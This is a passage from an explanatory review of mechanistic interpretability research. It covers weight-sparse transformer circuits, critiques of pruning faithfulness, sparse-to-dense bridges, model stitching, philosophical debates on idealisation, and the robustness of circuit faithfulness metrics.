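The two neurons and the head's channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. On ordinary code, the head's output is also positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this example because it was especially clear, and not all nodes are like it.

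Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. If each open bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it made this error even without pruning. Also as predicted, unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list caused the model to close the list with too many.

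These are good tests because they used the circuit to predict how the whole model would behave. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that the models may share a method, though the dense models could have failed for other reasons.

A third circuit tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that gives its value. When the name comes up again, a later head uses it to find that token and copies the type. The induction head works the same way, but here the researchers could trace the mechanism to individual channels. They were less sure they could have found this circuit, or the bracket circuit, without a task to guide them.

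### Sparsity, capability and cost

For a model of a given size, more zero weights mean smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. More training data also improved predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026.

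Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model break up those blocks. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on its matrix units but only about 60 trillion on its other units. The researchers expect that better software would reduce this difference but never eliminate it.

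### Doubts about the pruned circuits

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks that involved choosing pronouns, though only some did on a third task, predicting question marks. But Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that the full model doesn't use.

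In the clearest test, the pruned model had to output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a nonsense task that the model is unlikely to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have relied on the second method alone, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong. Drori also found nodes that changed meaning after pruning, and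 a circuit that spread its attention evenly where the full model attended to the name.

LayerNorm contributes to the problem. A pruned model has smaller activations, so LayerNorm scales them up more, and a few nodes can then have as much effect as many had before. When Drori held the scale at its original values, the circuits became much larger, but they generalised better in only one of the two models tested this way.

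Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits, and possibly less faithful ones. The criticism concerns the pruning method, not sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits don't pass stricter tests that replace a supposedly irrelevant node with any value it normally takes. The criticism applies less to their bracket experiments because those tested the unpruned model.

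Researchers can also test sparse models without pruning them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed one MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". The rule passed only if restoring the weight just where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it just elsewhere undid at most 25%, and the rule held up reliably on new text.

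| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

This is better evidence than circuit size that sparse training makes a network easier to interpret. But most of the nonzero weights still have no rule for when they matter, and such a rule doesn't explain what a weight does.

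### Bridges to a dense model

A readable sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder f, which turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder g, which turns them back. The decoder is linear, and the encoder is linear except that it keeps only the largest values.

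If hᵈ and hˢ are the residual streams of the dense and sparse models at the same depth, training adds three penalties to the usual prediction loss:

- **Translation error.** f(hᵈ) should be close to hˢ, and g(hˢ) close to hᵈ.
- **Dense to sparse.** The dense model runs up to some layer, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the run. The output should match the dense model's.
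- **Sparse to dense.** The sparse model starts and the dense model finishes, with the same target.

If a sparse model and its dense partner each have four attention and four MLP layers, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model supplies each layer. Training covers only runs that switch from one model to the other once.

The researchers then used a bridge to carry a change from one model to the other. They picked a channel in the sparse model's circuit and measured its activation a on the actual prompt and a′ on a contrasting one. They then added

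s · (a′ − a) · gᵢ

to the dense model's activations, where gᵢ is the direction that the bridge assigns to channel i, after a correction for scale, and s sets the strength from 0 to 1.

In the first experiment, the channel recorded the type of quote. The prompt had a double quote, and changing the channel to imitate a single quote made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, the channel marked lines that begin with words such as "while" and should end in a colon. Changing it on the line "return True" made the dense model more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker.

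Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They cover one four-layer dense model and two tasks, with one hand-picked channel and a separate bridged sparse model for each task. There has been little public follow-up. In *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, asher577 released a two-layer sparse model with bridges to a dense one, but no intervention results.

### What a bridge can prove

Work on model stitching, which joins the first part of one network to the last part of another through a trained map, gives reasons for caution. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports that a single linear map with an added constant can often join image networks that started from different random weights, with little loss of accuracy, which could mean that the networks represent images in similar ways. But Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also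 got high accuracy when they fed the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the map finds some input that produces the right answer, instead of the one the second network normally receives.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes the same problem in maps trained only for performance, and examines matching the activations directly as an alternative. The translation penalty matches activations directly for bridges, which makes bridges better evidence than ordinary stitching. But the sparse model was trained to fit the dense one, so a good match doesn't show that sparse and dense networks naturally learn the same solution.

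Even a perfect translation doesn't prove a shared algorithm. Suppose two networks add a, b and c. The first computes a + b and then adds c, while the second computes b + c and then adds a. Both keep the original numbers in the residual stream. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the streams after the first step are

first network: 1, 2, 3, and a + b = 3

second network: 1, 2, 3, and b + c = 5.

The second network never computes a + b, but a linear bridge can still translate its last entry as (a + b) − a + c, which is 3 − 1 + 3 = 5. The bridge is exact for every input, a similar formula works in the other direction, and every mixed run gives the right answer. If a + b is raised from 3 to 4 in the first network, the bridge changes the last entry in the second from 5 to 6, and both networks then answer 7.

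The quote experiment therefore supports only the claim that the dense model's activations contain a direction that affects which quote it predicts, and that the bridge can find this direction. It doesn't show that the sparse and dense models share an algorithm, because any model that closes strings correctly must carry the quote type forward somehow. Showing a shared algorithm would also require changing an earlier step, such as the quote detector, and checking that the dense model's attention moves away from the opening quote.

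A sparse unit may also have no single counterpart in a dense network. *Sparse Transformer* describes training a dense MLP layer with 1,024 neurons to copy a sparse layer with 8,192, only eight of which are active at a time. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. This shows how a dense layer can fit a sparse computation into fewer neurons, but a dense model trained directly on text may do it differently.

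### Starting from the dense model

Researchers can make a dense model sparser instead of training a separate sparse one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* did this with GPT-2 and measured how much the mechanism changed. After further training, the model used only 0.22% of its possible attention connections, with almost the same loss. On one copying prompt, 9 heads explained 90% of its behaviour, compared with 61 before. But the new circuit is easier to read partly because it differs from the original. On two other tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both versions, and the overlap between individual attention connections was 5–10%, against 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

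Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, stay closer to the original weights. They approximate a dense weight matrix W by a product of two sparse ones, A and B. For an input h,

hW ≈ hAB = Σᵢ (h · Aᵢ) Bᵢ,

where Aᵢ is a column of A and Bᵢ a row of B. Each term is a unit that reads from a few dimensions and writes to a few others, so researchers can ablate it separately. Fitting the factors took less than 1% of the data needed to train a transcoder of similar accuracy, and the resulting circuits had fewer edges.

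The method worked on a single MLP matrix in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Yan and colleagues also replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but then had to train the nonzero values further because the errors built up. A close approximation of the weights ties the circuit to the dense model more directly than a bridge does. But a matrix can be factored in many ways, so the model may not use the units that this method finds.

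## What counts as confirmation

The eight cases differ in what the researchers left out and in how strictly they tested the result on a full model.

| Case | Left out | Predicted | Strongest test passed on a full model | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit from attention-only transformers | MLP layers; LayerNorm in the equations | Two heads in sequence find and copy an earlier continuation | Both halves traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one confirmed by intervention | Two heads alone give only part of the effect |
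| Induction heads in large language models | How each head finds its target | Most in-context learning | Removing about ten heads from Llama-3-8B ends most of its success on a pattern task | Few-shot tasks whose answer is not in the prompt |
| Superposition | Correlated features; layers | Overlapping directions; loss falls as 1/width | Fitted exponent of 0.91 against a predicted 1 | Regular polytopes; neurons that mix unrelated features |
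| Modular addition | Number size; carries; ordinary text | Numbers on circles, added as angles | Zeroing 28 periodic neurons in Llama-3.1-8B cuts accuracy from 95% to 24% | Circles for the task's own modulus |
| In-context learning as gradient descent | Softmax; MLP layers; ordinary text | Examples in a prompt act as gradient steps | Updates similar to fine-tuning, in a transformer trained on regression | Matching fine-tuning in language models |
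| Formal models | Soft or content-dependent attention; training | Which tasks are easy or hard | C-RASP right on 13 of 16 tasks with longer inputs, in small transformers | Pretrained language models |
| Simplified copies | Weak directions; whatever a transcoder misses | Which features drive an output | Effects of removing features rank roughly as predicted (correlation 0.72) | Unusual inputs; response to small changes |
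| Sparse networks linked to dense ones | Most weights | A sparse channel has a dense counterpart | Editing the quote channel changes the dense model's quote | Weaker effect on a second task; earlier steps untested |

No one has confirmed every step of the toy algorithm in a language model in any of these cases. Most of the successful tests concern one part of the algorithm, such as where a head attends or what a group of neurons contributes.

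### What each test rules out

How much a result supports an account depends on what rival accounts predict. By Bayes' theorem,

new odds = old odds × P(result | account) / P(result | rival).

If a result has a probability of 0.9 under the account and 0.3 under its rival, observing it triples the odds in favour of the account. If the probability is 0.9 under both, the odds stay the same. For example, finding numbers arranged in a circle can't help a researcher choose between the Clock and Pizza algorithms, because both start from circles.

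Finding the expected structure is usually the weakest of the five tests. It shows that the full model has the part, but not that the model uses it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, reports that early researchers treated attention weights as a sign of causal importance until Serrano and Smith showed in 2019 that this sign was unreliable. Similarly, training with extra copying produced visible induction heads but did not consistently improve few-shot learning. Failing to find the structure isn't decisive either, because a head can do the same job by Q-composition instead of K-composition.

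Removing a part tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If the behaviour changes, the part isn't an idle by-product, but the test doesn't show what the part does, and a part that every task needs would pass too. Ablating random heads as a control helps only if those heads are otherwise comparable. Backup parts can also hide the effect of a removal. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay on toy models in neuroscience, describes a network with a single hidden neuron in which silencing one element at a time is misleading. The researchers who studied it silenced combinations of elements instead, and later applied this method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

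A sufficient circuit contains every essential step that varies between the test prompts. But a search for sufficient circuits can succeed too easily, as pruning did on Drori's nonsense task. Sufficiency is therefore better evidence when the circuit comes from a toy model than when it comes from searching the full model for anything that works.

A part of a model can pass several tests on one set of prompts without doing the same job on others. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) examines attention heads that a model needs and whose activations contain readable information. Restoring the heads' output repaired a damaged run on the same prompt, but moving their activations to a different prompt did not cleanly transfer the computation. The same method recovered known function vectors, so it can detect transfer. The result covers a limited set of heads, and the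 attempt to repeat it in Llama was invalid.

A number predicted in advance is hard to match by luck, because most values would refute the account. A match is weaker evidence if a rival account predicts the same number or if researchers already knew the answer. Both problems weaken the evidence from the superposition account's prediction that loss falls as 1/width.

### Adding back and the philosophy of idealisation

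In 1985, the philosopher Ernan McMullin gave an influential defence of adding back, the fifth test. As Bakshi (2022) explains in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*, a seminar handout, McMullin argued that corrections that aren't ad hoc should improve an idealised model's fit only if the model already captures some of the real structure. One of his examples is the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that don't attract each other. Allowing for their size and attraction makes the law fit real gases better.

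The induction circuit does fairly well by this standard. Giving longer matches more weight improved its fit by extending the same rule. The correction for parroting supports the circuit less because it adds a separate function. McMullin also valued a model's fertility, its ability to suggest successful further research. The induction account did well on fertility too, since it led to the successful experiment in which one-layer models could mix neighbouring keys.

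Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, doubt that modellers can simply reverse an idealisation. Using examples from economics, they draw on a distinction by Marcel Boumans between three kinds of assumption that "all else being equal" can hide:

- Some factors are absent from the model, as MLP layers are from attention-only transformers.
- Others seem small enough to neglect, like LayerNorm in the 2021 equations.
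- Others vary in reality but stay constant in the model, like the attention patterns in an attribution graph.

Adding a missing factor back to a model can change the parts already there. For example, MLP layers change the inputs to attention heads. The effects of omitted factors can also add up, even if each is small. Knuuttila and Morgan use the term "recomposing" for rebuilding a model to account for its missing causes.

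Knuuttila and Morgan also describe "reformulating", which is necessary when a model's mathematics depends on the simplification. Path expansion is an example because it stops at MLP neurons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers had to replace tokens with learned features, and the heads they found match names with titles instead of matching identical tokens. On Knuuttila and Morgan's view, the result is a new model developed from the old one, not the old one with its missing parts restored.

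The last two processes on their list are "concretising", which gives an abstract concept specific content, and "situating", which fits a model to a particular setting. They see no reason to expect one version to work everywhere.

Other philosophers are less pessimistic. *Defending De-idealization in Economic Modeling* discusses a model from the theory of industrial organisation and two more realistic versions of it, and concludes that economists often do replace idealised assumptions. Chua and Luo (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that physicists can scrutinise idealisations without fully reversing them. They distinguish procedures for doing this within a model, between models and through measurement. Most of the evidence on induction heads seems closest to the between-model kind, because researchers compared separately trained models with and without MLP layers.

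McMullin's argument works best if researchers can tell which parts of a model are accurate and which are distorted. Rice (2019) argues in *Models Don't Decompose That Way* that this is often impossible. GPT-2 gives some support to this view, because removing LayerNorm barely changed its loss on ordinary text but disabled the neurons that adjust its confidence.

Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a model can explain a system without getting its explanatory power from features the two share. They say the explanation depends on showing why many different systems behave alike and why the details that distinguish them are irrelevant. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* uses the physicists' term "universality class" for a set of systems that behave similarly despite large physical differences.

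On Batterman and Rice's account, an induction head in a toy model could explain the sudden improvement in large models even if the large models' heads work differently. Someone would have to show why the choice between K- and Q-composition, or the presence of MLP layers, makes no difference to that improvement. Studies of induction heads show similar behaviour in models of many sizes, but they don't show why these details make no difference. The superposition account of loss comes closer, because it derives the 1/width law from the geometry of overlapping vectors, regardless of what the vectors represent.

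Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that this view may be no different from the usual one, in which a model explains by sharing features with its target. The loss example illustrates the problem, because much of the reason to believe the explanation is that researchers measured the same kind of overlap in real language models. An engineer also couldn't use this kind of explanation to decide which head to edit.

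### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a complete set of measurements may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on a network small enough to check exhaustively. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true. Two of the many ways to do this are

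(a or b) and not (a and b)

(a and not b) or (b and not a).

The researchers first listed the parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each of these circuits as a logic gate. One neuron can allow several readings, as in this invented example:

| Inputs | Activation | Count as 1 above 0.3 | Count as 1 above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
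| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. Méloux and colleagues accepted a reading if the rest of the circuit also had a consistent interpretation. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps, as researchers do when they take an algorithm from a toy model and look for it in a full one. They counted a match only if it perfectly predicted the network's output after every patching intervention on those steps. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so in this case patching didn't identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it.

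As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't settle which one was right, because several could be equally simple.

These numbers partly reflect the task. XOR has only four possible inputs, which put few constraints on what a neuron might mean. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. A language model's far larger set of tasks and inputs may rule out more explanations, but the model also has far more parts. The researchers argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

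How much evidence an explanation needs depends on what it is for. If two explanations predict the same effects for every edit an engineer might make, the engineer can use either. But a claim that a language model uses *the same algorithm* as a toy model needs more evidence, since a different algorithm might pass the same tests.

### Faithfulness scores and the choice of ablation

Researchers often score a circuit by how much of the full model's performance it preserves. For the "John and Mary" task, the score is

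100 × (circuit's lead for the right name) / (full model's lead for the right name),

where the lead is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The original study of GPT-2 small reported 87%.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the method. Researchers can ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, at all token positions or only some, and can replace activations with averages or with values from another prompt. Depending on these choices, scores for the same circuit ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The median was well above 100% when they ablated connections at specific positions, the method that best matches how the original study described its circuit.

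The score also depends on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging the leads first gives the circuit a score of 100%. Calculating the circuit's lead as a percentage of the model's on each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The first method gives 100% even though the circuit's lead differs from the model's on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found a large spread between prompts in GPT-2 too, so they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

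Some of these disagreements are about what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer, compiled by Tracr from a known program, that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers replace its activation with zeros (zero ablation), which destroys the positional information, but not if they replace it with the activation from another input, which changes nothing. Three automatic search methods appeared to make mistakes when the researchers judged them against the zero-ablation circuit, but all three found the circuit perfectly when its definition matched the method of ablation.

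Tracr's networks are unusual because most of their weights are zero. To test the methods on more realistic networks, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, trained 86 transformers to follow chosen circuits while keeping more ordinary weights. During training, they patched a step in the intended program and the corresponding part of the network, and penalised any difference between the results. They also patched parts outside the circuit and penalised any effect on the output. Without this second penalty, some of those parts still influenced the answer.

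Gupta and colleagues compared search methods on 16 of these models and found clear differences that earlier comparisons had left uncertain. A method that patches connections one at a time did better than one that learns which nodes to keep. But each network performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition, so a method that succeeds on these networks could still fail on a language model.

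### From one architecture to another

Many well-known circuits come from models with standard multi-head attention, in which each head has its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared Pythia models, which use standard attention, with Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The table shows how many heads Venkatesh had to ablate to cause 80% of the possible damage on each task.

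| Model | Attention | "John and Mary" task | Repeated random tokens | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is. This is a good reason not to assume that a circuit found in Pythia will look the same in Qwen. The case that grouped-query attention causes the difference is weaker because, as Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training method.

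The counts may also exaggerate the difference. Ablating one shared key-value head disrupts every query head that uses it, six or seven in these Qwen models. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both the name task and factual recall is in the first layer. Ablating it might disrupt something many tasks need, in which case the head isn't a circuit for either one. Venkatesh's controls used heads in other layers, so they don't rule this out.

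Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, also warn that findings from standard attention may not carry over to grouped-query attention, but the difference they measured is in the opposite direction. They zeroed individual heads in six models and counted how often a correct answer changed. The most influential head changed 43–63% of answers in the models they list as standard and 20% in those they list as grouped. However, they list Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had the highest rate (63%), as standard, whereas Venkatesh lists it with 12 query heads and two key-value heads, which would make it grouped. If Venkatesh's description is right, Usama and Chang's comparison doesn't show that single heads matter less under grouped-query attention.

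### Formal standards

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, propose explicit conditions for a valid interpretation. They divide the network into steps and write the interpretation as a program with the same number of steps. One function translates activations into the program's symbols, and another translates the symbols back. Four axioms must then hold on nearly all inputs:

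1. If the network and the program both run from the start, their results match after every step.
2. If a single step of the program receives the network's own translated activations, its result matches the network's.
3. If the program replaces all the network's steps up to some point and the network finishes the run, the final output stays the same.
4. If the program replaces only one step, the final output stays the same.

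The first and third axioms are stricter because errors can build up. If each of four steps is right on 95% of inputs and the errors are independent, all four are right on only about 81% of inputs (0.95⁴). Errors also build up in practice when transcoders replace every MLP layer at once.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(a or b) and (b or not c)" can be true because setting b to true satisfies both clauses. The formulas in the study had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76% of the test formulas. The researchers concluded that the first layer reads the clauses and the second checks possible assignments of true and false to the variables, of which there are at most 32.

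Palumbo and colleagues also compared their standard with the evidence that Nanda and colleagues gave in 2023 for their account of modular addition, the best-known complete account of a toy network. They think this evidence resembles the checks required by the second and fourth axioms, which test steps separately, but not those required by the first and third. The axioms don't guarantee a unique interpretation, and Palumbo and colleagues say they may not be sufficient in every case. The axioms apply to explanations of a model's full behaviour on a task, and researchers rarely have such an explanation for a language model.

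A different approach compares two models without first describing their algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, start from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test works as follows:

1. Take two models and make a variant of each by changing only parts outside its circuit, so that its algorithm should stay the same.
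2. Check whether each model's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model.
3. Repeat this n times with new variants, and let s be the number of times the model's own variant was closer, out of 2n comparisons.
4. Compute the score 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two models share an algorithm, the variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If the variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. With ten repetitions and s = 12, the score is 0.8.

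Sun and Toneva first checked the method on transformers built to decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote four algorithms that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

Sun and Toneva then tested GPT-2 and Pythia models on the "John and Mary" task. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found similar circuits within each family and different ones between them. Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B tested as equivalent on this task, so Sun and Toneva suggest that researchers could interpret the smaller model and apply the result to the larger one. This is the same inference as from a toy model to a full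 one, with an added test of whether the two models are equivalent.

The test still depends on earlier work, because making the variants requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. If the ablation method affects which parts are judged to be outside, it affects the score too. Models in the same family also share an architecture and much of their training, which could by themselves make their activations similar. Usama and Chang, using a different measure of similarity, found that untrained language models resemble one another more than trained ones do (0.86 against 0.61).

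Such comparisons can also miss differences in how models compute. Sun and Toneva measure how well a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's. By this measure, the two networks that add three numbers in different orders would count as equivalent, because a linear map turns one network's activations exactly into the other's.
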